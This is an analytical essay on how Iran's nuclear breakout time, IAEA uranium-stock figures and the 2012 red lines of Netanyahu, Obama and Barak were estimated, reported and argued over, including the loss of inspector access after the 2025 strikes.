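The official estimate before the agreement was two to three months, but sources disagree about which period that describes. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) applies it to the time before the interim deal of November 2013, while the same organisation's *Understanding the JCPOA* applies it to the time after. Albright's institute estimated that the interim deal lengthened breakout time from between 1 and 1.6 months to about two months.

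Iran's breakout time began to shrink in 2019, when it started exceeding the agreement's limits. For February 2020, Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months, within a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Most of the uncertainty arose because the IAEA had reported part of Iran's stock as enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent, without giving an average. If most of it was near 4.5 percent, Iran already had enough enriched uranium to produce the material for one bomb in 3.1 months. If the average was 3.5 percent, Iran would have to add some natural uranium and would need 4.6 months.

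The range is also slightly too wide because the upper figure includes two thirds of a month for set-up and the lower one includes none. Adding set-up raises the lower figure to 3.5 months.

By June 2022 the institute estimated a breakout time of zero, using 60 percent uranium as the target. The US government still used 90 percent, and a State Department official had estimated as little as one week that March. The estimates sound very different even though they describe nearly the same stock and the same plants.

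Edelson, in *U.S. general*, reports that General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that the official estimate of breakout time had fallen from between 10 and 15 days to presumably less than a week. In May, Kruse (2025), in *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, told Congress that the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time for a first device at "probably less than one week".

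The agency did not publish its assumptions, but the simple formula makes the figure plausible. Producing 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from 60 percent material takes about 56 to 113 SWU, depending on how enriched the tails are. The 5,060 IR-1s that the agreement allowed would need between four and a half and nine days, plus set-up time. In 2015 that limit on machines meant a breakout time of months, but ten years later, with a large stock at 60 percent, it would have meant days.

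| Estimate | Situation | Breakout time | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Institute | Early 2015, 9,000 machines | 6 to 7 months, or 3 with the enriched stock | 5,000 SWU per bomb; 1 SWU per machine |
| Wisconsin Project | Late 2015, 9,000 machines | 6.8 months, or 1.6 with the enriched stock | 4,000 SWU per bomb; 0.79 SWU per machine |
| Albright and Burkhard | January 2016, the agreement's limits | 12.4 months, or 7 to 8 with stored advanced machines | Correction for inefficient plants |
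| Albright and Burkhard | February 2020 | 3.8 months | Stored advanced machines return to use |
| Albright and Burkhard | June 2022 | Zero | 60 percent uranium is good enough |
| Kruse | May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Not published |

### The nine to twelve months of 2026

In May 2026, news reports put the time Iran needed at nine months to a year. A figure from the year before was "less than one week." The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that the strikes of June 2025 set Iran back about fiftyfold.

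*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three anonymous people familiar with US intelligence assessments. Two of them said that before the June 2025 strikes, the agencies thought Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a bomb in around three to six months. After the strikes, the estimate for both tasks together rose to between nine months and a year, and the war that began in February 2026 did not change it.

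On a like-for-like comparison, the strikes made the time Iran would need to build a bomb two or three times longer. This estimate needs some caution because the sources described outlying assessments as well as a broad consensus among the agencies. Albright also told Reuters that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made Iran's ability to build a working bomb much more uncertain.

Particle's news summary *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran’s Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged* soon mislabeled the figure of nine to twelve months as "breakout time", redefining the term to include building a device. The same confusion appeared in 2015, when a Good Morning America report described Iran's breakout time of two to three months as the time it needed "to actually produce a bomb".

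A coincidence may have encouraged people to confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a bomb. When the 2015 talks ended, American intelligence agencies thought that weaponization would take Iran about a year and could be done during enrichment. Under the agreement, enriching enough uranium for a bomb would also take a year, so for the first years the official estimate was one year for both breakout and a finished weapon. Before the agreement, enrichment would have taken only two to three months, but a weapon would still have taken about a year because of weaponization.

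By 2022, estimates of how long Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb had diverged widely from estimates of how long it would need to build one. That year a State Department official put the first at one week or more and the second at about a year. In 2023 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain why his figure was shorter. The Congressional Research Service calls the current estimate for weaponization unclear.

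Nobody outside government can now calculate breakout time in the usual sense. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Enrichment capacity may therefore be close to zero, and a calculation that divides by it gives no useful answer. If Iran has a small undiscovered plant, breakout time could be weeks. Iran's stock of enriched uranium is also uncertain because inspectors have not been able to check it since the strikes.

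### What the clock leaves out

Davenport and Masterson object that breakout estimates often assume the worst case, in which Iran reconfigures its machines quickly, few of them break, and no step goes wrong. Albright and Burkhard partly agree, and call their figure a realistic minimum, not a best guess or an average. They argue that nobody can assign probabilities to all the ways an Iranian dash might go, so it makes sense to estimate the fastest one that fits what is known. Their method does correct for inefficiency, which raises the estimate for more than 18,000 IR-1s and a large stock of 3.5 percent uranium from about 1.3 months with the simple division to 2.2 months.

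Their defence makes sense for someone planning a response, who needs to know how little time there might be. It is weaker when a headline gives the figure as the time Iran "needs".

Analysts disagree more about the omission of weaponization. Davenport and Masterson point out that building a weapon and then fitting it to a missile would give governments more time to act. They cite a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that Iran was six months from having the material and two years from having a bomb. Albright and Burkhard reply that this work would probably happen at secret sites, perhaps without anyone noticing until Iran tested a bomb, so the most practical strategy is to prevent Iran from accumulating the material.

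They disagree about whether outsiders could find and stop the work once the uranium had left the inspected plants. A US intelligence spokesperson said in 2024 that the United States could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. Events since June 2025 are less reassuring. The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to confirm this. Finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium is different from detecting a weapons effort, but a government that wanted to intervene late would probably have to do both.

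Breakout time also covers material for only one bomb, and Davenport and Masterson doubt that Iran would risk war for a single untested weapon. Producing material for several would take longer and raise the chance of discovery. This argument was strong while Iran kept to the 300 kg cap, because Iran would have had to start almost from scratch for each bomb after the first, but it weakened as the stock grew. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran could have material for two bombs within a month, three in six weeks and five in six months. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* estimated that by late 2024 Iran could have enough for five or six in less than two weeks.

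The number of bombs the uranium stock could supply became a more informative measure than breakout time, because breakout time had almost stopped changing. A government learns something new about the time it has when breakout time falls from twelve months to six, but not when it falls from one week to five days, even if the stock has doubled in the meantime.

Breakout calculations, including the official one-year estimate, assume that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government had judged Iran more likely to use secret ones, which Heinonen calls a "sneak-out", because inspectors would almost certainly notice a breakout at the declared sites.

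A low cap on the stock of enriched uranium would also slow a secret plant, though limits on declared centrifuges would not. Albright and Burkhard estimated in 2020 that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could make enough material for a bomb in about 3.1 months if Iran fed it with low-enriched uranium from the declared sites. The same plant would need much longer if it had to start with natural uranium.

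Breakout time is also counted from when Iran begins its dash, which may be well before anyone notices. Heinonen therefore argued that it should cover the time needed to detect a violation and the time needed to act on it. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, he expected detection within two weeks at worst, and formal action by the IAEA's board one or two weeks later. If Iran did try to hide it, laboratory analysis of samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples at least another month. He wrote that this would leave only three or four months to act, which fits a breakout time of six or seven months. With a breakout time of one year, the same delay would leave about nine months.

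This is the best justification for the one-year target, and it explains why the clock's defenders use it mainly to estimate how much time remains to respond. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* assumed that Iran would have a nuclear weapons capability once it could break out in roughly four weeks. Iran had met this standard by 2022 at the latest. Heinonen's timetable for a concealed violation is about a dozen times as long as a one-week breakout time.

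Breakout time does not measure what Iran intended to do. Between 2019 and June 2020 it fell from about a year to between three and six months, while the State Department assessed that Iran was not working on a weapon. Iran announced each breach to the IAEA beforehand and said it would reverse the breaches if it got sanctions relief. In 2025 Kruse gave the breakout estimate of less than a week in the same paragraph as the judgement that Iran "almost certainly is not producing nuclear weapons". Just Security found that by mid-2025 people agreed on Iran's capacity to enrich, which breakout time measures, but disagreed about its ability and intention to build a weapon.

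Davenport and Masterson worry that a short breakout time creates the impression that somebody must stop Iran before it finishes producing the material, which can become an argument for military action. The calculation doesn't support that inference. Many countries with enrichment plants could produce a bomb's worth of uranium fairly quickly, and nobody proposes military action against them. Iran's breakout time of a few weeks was alarming because of what people had concluded about Iran from other evidence.

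### Why the number spread without its assumptions

Anyone can compare a breakout time of a year with one of two months, whereas few members of Congress could have said whether 5,060 centrifuges was a lot. Diplomats, sanctions officials and military planners also work in weeks and months, so the unit suits their decisions. Davenport and Masterson think breakout time appeals to policymakers because it is a single quantity that sets a time frame for intervention.

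Officials could also discuss breakout time publicly. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an unclassified proxy for Iran's weapons capability in the 2015 talks. What American agencies knew about Iranian weapons work was largely secret, but centrifuge counts and uranium stocks appeared in the IAEA's reports, so outside groups could calculate breakout time themselves and dispute the government's result. Their answers were broadly similar, which gave the figure a credibility that a purely official estimate would have lacked. Both sides could use the figure, since people could accept the twelve-month estimate and still disagree about whether it was long enough.

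The assumptions had none of these advantages. The estimated breakout time under the agreement was twelve months if Iran left 1,000 centrifuges in storage, and seven if it brought them back into use. Explaining this takes a paragraph, which politicians defending the agreement had no reason to provide and journalists with one line for the figure had no room to print.

Breakout estimates for different dates can mislead when they use different assumptions. Albright and Burkhard used the same calculator to estimate 12.4 months for January 2016 and 3.8 months for February 2020, but the first estimate assumes Iran's advanced centrifuges stay in storage and the second assumes they are brought back. If both estimates include those centrifuges, breakout time fell by about half, from seven or eight months to 3.8, rather than by more than two thirds.

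## How inspectors made the numbers public

Analysts mostly agreed about how much uranium Iran had, even when they disagreed about its breakout time, because they took the figure from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The most quoted figure, 440.9 kg, is the agency's estimate of how much 60 percent enriched uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing.

### From the plant to the podium

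Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency, which came into force in 1974, obliges Iran to report its nuclear material, supply design information for its nuclear facilities, and let inspectors check both. Operators at an enrichment plant record the uranium that goes in and comes out, and Iran's reports start from those records. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare the results with what Iran declared. They also swab surfaces inside the plant, and laboratories can measure the enrichment of single microscopic particles from the swabs. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. Together these methods give the agency what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that saves inspectors from remeasuring everything on each visit.

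Inspectors watch highly enriched uranium most closely. They aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of it within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). They were at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, on 10 June 2025, and at the pilot plant at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, the next day.

The IAEA reported the result of that work in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 3 September. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg stock. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran had supplied and from the plants' past output. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg since mid-May, where the previous report's coverage ended.

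The agency labelled the report "For official use only" and sent it to its board and the UN Security Council. The Associated Press published the 440.9 kg figure the same day in *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025). The board lifted the restriction eight days later. Reports usually become public this way. The agency's June 2026 report was dated 4 June, and the board released it on 10 June, a day after the Institute for Science and International Security published its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

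Analysts work quickly because the reports contain nearly all the data they need. In November 2024, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso took two days to turn a new report into an estimate of how much weapon-grade uranium Iran could produce (*Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, 2024). Officials then repeat the figures in speeches. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board in March 2025 that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had risen from 182 to 275 kg in a quarter, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025).

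### How 440.9 kg became ten bombs

The count of ten bombs rests on the significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235. That amount allows for losses during processing, so it is larger than the weight of material in a finished device. Inspectors use it to decide how often and how closely to look. At 60 percent enrichment

25 / 0.60 = 41.7 kg of uranium per bomb, and 440.9 / 41.7 = 10.6 bombs,

which most people round down to ten. The table applies the same rule to earlier readings. The figure for May 2025 is the June estimate minus the 32.3 kg that Iran had added since.

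| Date | Uranium at up to 60 percent | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 43.1 kg | 1.0 |
| Late 2024 | 182 kg | 4.4 |
| Early 2025 | 275 kg | 6.6 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.8 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

The stock grew much faster from the end of 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran had responded to a critical board resolution that November by announcing it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent uranium.

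"Ten bombs" sounds more exact than it is. The agency reports uranium enriched to *up to* 60 percent, so the true U-235 content may be a little lower. The count also leaves out 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, which is on the border between two of the agency's categories. At exactly 20 percent it would add one and a half significant quantities, and at 19.9 percent only half of one. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Grossi told the Associated Press the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, and added that this did not mean Iran had one.

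Still, expressing 440.9 kg of uranium as enough for ten bombs made the amount meaningful to the many people who couldn't tell from the weight whether it was a lot, just as breakout time had made centrifuge numbers easier to understand.

### Why rivals quote the same table

If Israel had announced the 440.9 kg figure based on its own intelligence, Iran could have called it a lie, Russia could have called it propaganda, and Washington would not have known whether Moscow privately believed it. For a fact to serve as a focal point, each party must know it and know that the others know it, which game theorists call *common knowledge*. Intelligence agencies are badly placed to create common knowledge because they can seldom show their evidence without exposing its source, and their governments usually have a stake in the answer. The false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 gave other governments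 another reason to be wary of such announcements.

The IAEA avoids most of these problems. It gives the same report to all 35 members of its board, including governments that back Iran, and the press has it within hours. An American delegate who cites the size of Iran's uranium stockpile knows that the Russian delegate has read the same figure. Netanyahu relied on these reports at the UN in 2012, saying that his account came from them and not from secret intelligence.

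Iran quotes the reports too. In November 2025 its ambassador argued in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) that the latest one "clearly indicates" that American and Israeli attacks had caused the present circumstances. Ten months later, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments thanked Grossi for his reports and praised the agency's work as "professional, independent, and impartial". Both sides already read the agency's findings, though they drew opposite lessons from them.

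Iran's own declarations also went into the 440.9 kg estimate, which makes the figure awkward for Tehran to deny. Iran accepted a role for the agency even after the bombing. The Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which carries a Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report, describes a memorandum that Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June 2026. The memorandum left the handling of Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement and listed on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as one method. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over, but two governments at war had agreed on who would check any dilution, whereas AI has no inspectorate that rivals could name in such a document.

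Iran's acceptance was always partial. It stopped implementing the 2015 agreement's inspection measures in 2021, and after the board found it in breach in June 2025, it attacked the agency politically and accused Grossi of partiality (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The agency's uranium measurements held up better in this dispute than its judgements on compliance. An inspectorate can measure neutrally and still be unable to persuade the state it inspects that its judgements are neutral.

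### The particles at 83.7 percent

On 21 January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found that Iran was running two groups of centrifuges in a way substantially different from what it had declared. They took surface samples the next day. Iran had told the agency that these machines enriched uranium to no more than 60 percent, but the samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, according to an Associated Press report on PBS News.

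The agency told Iran that this was inconsistent with its declaration and asked where the particles had come from, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred during a transition period. Enrichment levels do spike by accident, though the Reuters report in TimesLIVE (2023) called this spike relatively large.

The particles did not lead to an attack on Iran, and the agency closed the matter on 31 May. It had assessed Iran's information as "not inconsistent with Iran's explanation" and had no further questions "at this stage", according to The National's *Iran has resolved two inquiries from inspectors, IAEA report says* (2023). Inspectors had found the evidence compatible with an accident but had not shown that the spike was one. A day later the Institute for Science and International Security (2023) still described the episode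 as a new safeguards issue that had begun with an undeclared change.

The response was mild mainly because inspectors had found only a few particles, too little for a bomb. FDD's *Iran Enriched Uranium to Near Atomic-Weapons Grade, IAEA Confirms* (2023), from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, noted that inspectors had found no corresponding stockpile. In practice, governments were watching for a level of enrichment combined with a useful amount of uranium, although public argument usually mentioned only the level.

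The inquiry also gave governments a reason to wait. For four months, anyone who did not want a crisis could point out that the agency was still discussing the particles with Iran. If an intelligence service had leaked the finding instead, governments would have had no inquiry to wait for, and each would have had to decide at once whether to believe it.

It is hard to know how much this case proves. Governments may have stayed calm because they trusted the agency, because they did not want a war in 2023, or because the particles were enriched to 83.7 percent, below the 90 percent they had in mind. Particles above 90 percent would have been a better test.

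The agency presented the episode as evidence that it could detect and report such changes, according to Metzler (2023). That is fair for the change to the machines, which the agency reported on 1 February, eleven days after finding it. But it did not confirm the particles to member states until 28 February, 37 days after taking the samples, when American officials thought Iran might need only a week or so to produce material for a bomb. Inspectors on site could notice odd behaviour faster than laboratories could, so their access to the plants mattered more than the precision of their measurements.

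### Losing the readings

The agency had lost some of its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear program before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement. The agency concluded that it would never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. From then on, inspectors could report how much enriched uranium Iran held at its declared sites, but not how many centrifuges it might have elsewhere.

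The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) confirms that the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. That day Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. The agency planned to inspect the site on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the inspectors never went.

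On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded site. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

Inspectors regained some access to Iran's sites, but it then shrank again. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by 11 November inspectors had carried out eleven inspections since late August, all at undamaged sites. The UN had also reimposed sanctions, and on 20 November, when the board passed another resolution on Iran, Tehran declared the Cairo agreement void. After the war that began in February 2026, inspectors got into the Bushehr power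 plant but not into any of the sites that held the disputed uranium.

By June 2026 the agency wrote that it could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Its report of 13 November restated the problem in legal terms. According to The Times of Israel, the central finding is that inspectors cannot conclude there was "no diversion" of the material Iran had declared. The agency deliberately avoided saying that Iran had diverted material, and Tabnak introduced its Persian text by explaining that the report did not prove diversion. That is correct, but the agency's job is to give other states confidence that nothing has gone missing, and it could not do so.

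The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets in June 2025, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also believes that much of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium was in those tunnels, so the plant and its feedstock may be in the same place, and inspectors are not allowed in.

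Positions hardened after the report came out. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and repeated Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had come fairly close to condemning the strikes on the first day of the bombing, when he reminded the board of resolutions that call attacks on peaceful nuclear sites a violation of the UN Charter, but Iran wanted him to go further.

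### A percentage that nobody can read

People still use the 440.9 kg figure, although the inspections that produced it have ended, because nobody has a better one. In November 2026, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) gave Iran's stock as 972 pounds, the same amount. The figure is for one day in June 2025 and doesn't reflect anything Iran has done since.

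The gap in the agency's reports weakens a red line at 90 percent more than it weakens the stock figure. A government that threatens to attack if Iran enriches to 90 percent can no longer tell from those reports whether Iran has done so. If Iran is staying below the line, it has no trusted way to show this, so it gets no credit for restraint. Each side could then act on its worst guess about the other.

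Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Iran might have been removing uranium, sealing the tunnels against another attack or clearing debris, and images cannot show the enrichment level of a truck's cargo. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This is reassuring about large plants but less so about a small one, since uranium at 60 percent needs so little further enrichment.

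Governments now argue partly about inspectors' access instead of the enrichment percentage. The board's resolutions of June and September 2026 focused on Iran's failure to report its material and admit inspectors. As a marker, access has some of the merits of Schelling's "no gas" rule, since everyone can see whether inspectors are inside. But it reveals much less about Iran's intentions than the percentage does, because a state hiding bomb work would keep inspectors out, and so might a state that feared their findings would help someone choose targets. Iran has expressed that fear. After the US military offered up to $20 million for information on the country's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency about the need to keep inspection data confidential.

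If inspectors return, they will easily be able to measure enrichment levels, because a sample from a cylinder will show its level as well as before. Establishing that nothing is missing will be much harder. Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* describes rebuilding a full picture as a long and difficult process. One bomb's worth at 60 percent is about 9.5 percent of the last known stock, so inspectors would have to account for more than nine tenths of it, some of it perhaps under collapsed tunnels, to rule out that Iran had set aside enough for one weapon. Iran could blame any shortfall on the bombing, and the agency might have no way to check.

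## Where Netanyahu and Obama drew the line in 2012

In 2012 governments could follow Iran's uranium stocks in the IAEA's reports but still had to decide how much would justify an attack. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and US President Barack Obama both promised to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu wanted the red line drawn at a certain amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent, while Obama drew it at Iran getting a weapon. Iran could get closer to a bomb without crossing either line.

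### Four ways round a red line

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a contest. One state tries to gain something by *fait accompli*, a quick move that leaves its opponent to accept the loss or start a fight. The opponent draws red lines to prevent such moves. Altman, a political scientist, argues that four weaknesses make a line especially easy to get round:

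- An *arbitrary* line lies at a point that looks much like the points on either side of it, so a challenger can use salami tactics to get past it.
- An *imprecise* line leaves doubt about what counts as crossing. A challenger can advance into the doubtful zone and claim to have complied. In the 1960s Israel promised the United States not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Its ambassador later argued that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced.
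- An *incomplete* line blocks only some of the routes to the same result. For example, a state that may not produce plutonium can still enrich uranium.
- An *unverifiable* line forbids something that outsiders cannot reliably detect, so a challenger can cross it in secret. Iraq worked on uranium enrichment in the 1980s, and other governments learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

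Altman's evidence comes from territorial disputes and two Cold War crises. He collected every case since 1918 in which one state seized land from another by fait accompli, and found that two thirds of the seizures were in grey areas, meaning ambiguous stretches of border or islands awkwardly placed between two countries. That is a large share, since such places make up a small part of the world's frontiers. But states may also seize these places because they already claim them, in which case the ambiguity is only part of the cause.

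Soldiers cross a border on a particular day, but a uranium stock grows by a few kilograms at a time, so it is harder to say when anything has happened. If Altman is right about borders, the same weaknesses should matter at least as much for a limit on enrichment.

### The speech of 27 September 2012

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), Netanyahu explained his choice of line by comparing a nuclear weapon's enriched uranium to gunpowder and its detonator to a fuse. He said that Iran needed many years, and thousands of centrifuges in very big plants, to enrich the uranium. It could make the detonator in less than a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom. He said foreign intelligence services might never find that workshop, or the small facility where Iran could assemble the bomb.

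Netanyahu therefore wanted the line on enrichment, because enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations that "we can definitely see and credibly target". He said the important question was at what stage others could no longer stop Iran, rather than when it would have a bomb. He answered those who trusted intelligence agencies to spot the later steps by saying that the agencies had missed a huge enrichment plant under a mountain for more than two years.

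Like Schelling's buyer of votes, Netanyahu had settled for something he could observe. He also required that Israel or its allies be able to bomb it. A stock of uranium could meet the first requirement but not the second. Inspectors could measure it exactly on Monday, and by Friday Iran could have moved it to a place that no air force knew about.

Netanyahu also claimed that red lines prevent wars. He cited NATO's declaration that an attack on one member was an attack on all, and a recent American warning to Iran not to close the Strait of Hormuz, after which Iran backed off. Both lines concern acts that everyone would notice, such as an army invading West Germany or a navy closing a shipping lane. But nobody outside the plant would notice when a stock of uranium gas reached a given weight.

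His third example was the Cuban missile crisis, which supports his argument less well. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union in September 1962 against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and it installed them anyway. He got them removed with a naval blockade, the threat of an attack and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In Schelling's terms, deterrence had failed and Kennedy had to resort to compellence.

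### What "90 percent" meant

Netanyahu then held up a drawing of a round bomb with a fuse, divided into three stages. Iran had to produce enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb in the first stage, enrich it to a medium level in the second, and enrich it to a high level in the third. He said that Iran had finished the first stage, which put it 70 percent of the way, and would finish the second by the following spring or summer. He said the last stage would take a few months, or possibly a few weeks. Then he drew a red line with a marker pen. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for Clear Red Line on Iran* places it just below the label "final stage", where Iran would be 90 percent of the way to having enough weapon-grade material.

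Netanyahu's line came at the end of the second stage, when Iran would have a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to only 20 percent. The percentages on his drawing were shares of the total enrichment work, about nine tenths of which is complete by the time uranium reaches 20 percent. Weapon-grade uranium is also enriched to 90 percent, so many people mistakenly thought he was threatening war if Iran enriched to that level.

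Netanyahu cited IAEA reports as his source, but they contained only the underlying data, not the 70 and 90 percent figures. Arms Control Wonk pointed out that the agency lists the weight of uranium at each enrichment level and does not presume that Iran is heading for a bomb. Somebody in Israel had converted those weights into percentages of progress towards a weapon, and the drawing did not show how.

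The line confused specialists too. In *Beyond the Red Line* (2012), Michael Herzog, a retired Israeli general who later became ambassador to the United States, described the confusion and named both readings, but he seems to have labeled the correct one, 90 percent of the way to a bomb, as the mistake.

The error mattered because a line at 90 percent enrichment would have let Iran accumulate any amount of 20 percent uranium without provoking an attack. With a large enough stockpile, the last step to 90 percent would have been short enough to finish before anybody had agreed on a response.

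### How much uranium would cross the line

Netanyahu did not give a weight in his speech, but Israeli officials later indicated that the limit was 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, according to *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013). Experts cited in *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'*, a March 2013 Reuters report in The Forward, said one bomb would require 240 to 250 kg. The Israeli journalist Ron Ben Yishai, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, estimated about 260 kg.

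The Reuters report specifies that the weight is for the gas, which is only about two thirds uranium:

240 × 0.676 ≈ 162 kg of uranium, and 162 × 0.20 ≈ 32 kg of U-235.

That is more than the 25 kg in a significant quantity, so enough would remain even if nearly a quarter of the U-235 were lost in the tails during the last step. Somebody who mistook 240 kg for the weight of the uranium alone would get 48 kg of U-235, almost enough for two bombs by the same measure.

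The line was based on the IAEA's significant quantity, which people also disputed. An anonymous Arms Control Wonk post argued that a first weapon would realistically need less, so Iran had probably passed the real threshold already. The post still called this a minor objection, because any distinct and recognisable point would serve to stop Iran from advancing by small steps to weapon-grade uranium. Schelling would have agreed, but the argument supports "20 percent" better than "240 kg at 20 percent", since few people outside the debate would have recognised the weight.

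Netanyahu also described the limit in terms of time. He said Iran must stop before it finished the second stage, and before it was "a few months away or a few weeks away" from enough uranium for a weapon. Two weeks later Michael Singh of the Washington Institute, in *Defining Our Red Lines* (2012), cited a new estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. If "a few months" includes two to four, Iran had arguably passed the time limit before Netanyahu set it, although its stock of 20 percent uranium was still months short of completing the second stage.

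Herzog also took the speech to mean that any enrichment above 20 percent would cross the line. That was a sensible rule, and easier to state than a limit by weight, but Netanyahu had not said it.

### Obama's line and Barak's

Obama already had a red line. *Hot Debate Over Red Lines*, from JINSA, an American think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, complained that most press accounts had missed this. It argued that Israel disliked where the American line was and doubted that Washington would enforce it. Netanyahu had said that month that governments which refused to set red lines for Iran had no moral right to put a red light in front of Israel.

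In September 2012 Obama told a reporter that his line was "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon". The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research institute that had reviewed the administration's statements in February, found that officials had not defined what acquiring a weapon meant, though enrichment to 90 percent might be an "indicator" of it. That left open whether Iran would cross the line by producing weapon-grade uranium, by assembling a device or by testing one. In March 2013 Obama told Israeli television that Iran would need "over a year or so" to develop a weapon and that he did not want to cut it too close. Reuters paraphrased his line as Iran reaching the verge of a bomb, which is earlier than having one.

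Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, proposed a third marker. He warned in 2012 that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", the point at which its sites would be too well protected for an attack to stop the programme. His main concern was Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain.

| Line | What would cross it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu | About 240 kg of gas at 20 percent | Anyone reading IAEA reports |
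| Obama | A nuclear weapon | Intelligence agencies, perhaps |
| Barak | Sites too well protected to attack | Israeli military planners |

Barak's marker, the zone of immunity, could explain Israeli urgency but made a poor red line. The United States had heavier bombs than Israel, so Iran would enter Israel's zone of immunity before America's, and two allies with the same goal would be working to different deadlines. Iran could not know where the threshold was, because that depended on Israeli secrets. Above all, a threat to bomb Iran after it had become immune to bombing would be empty, so Israel could use the zone only as a deadline for attacking first.

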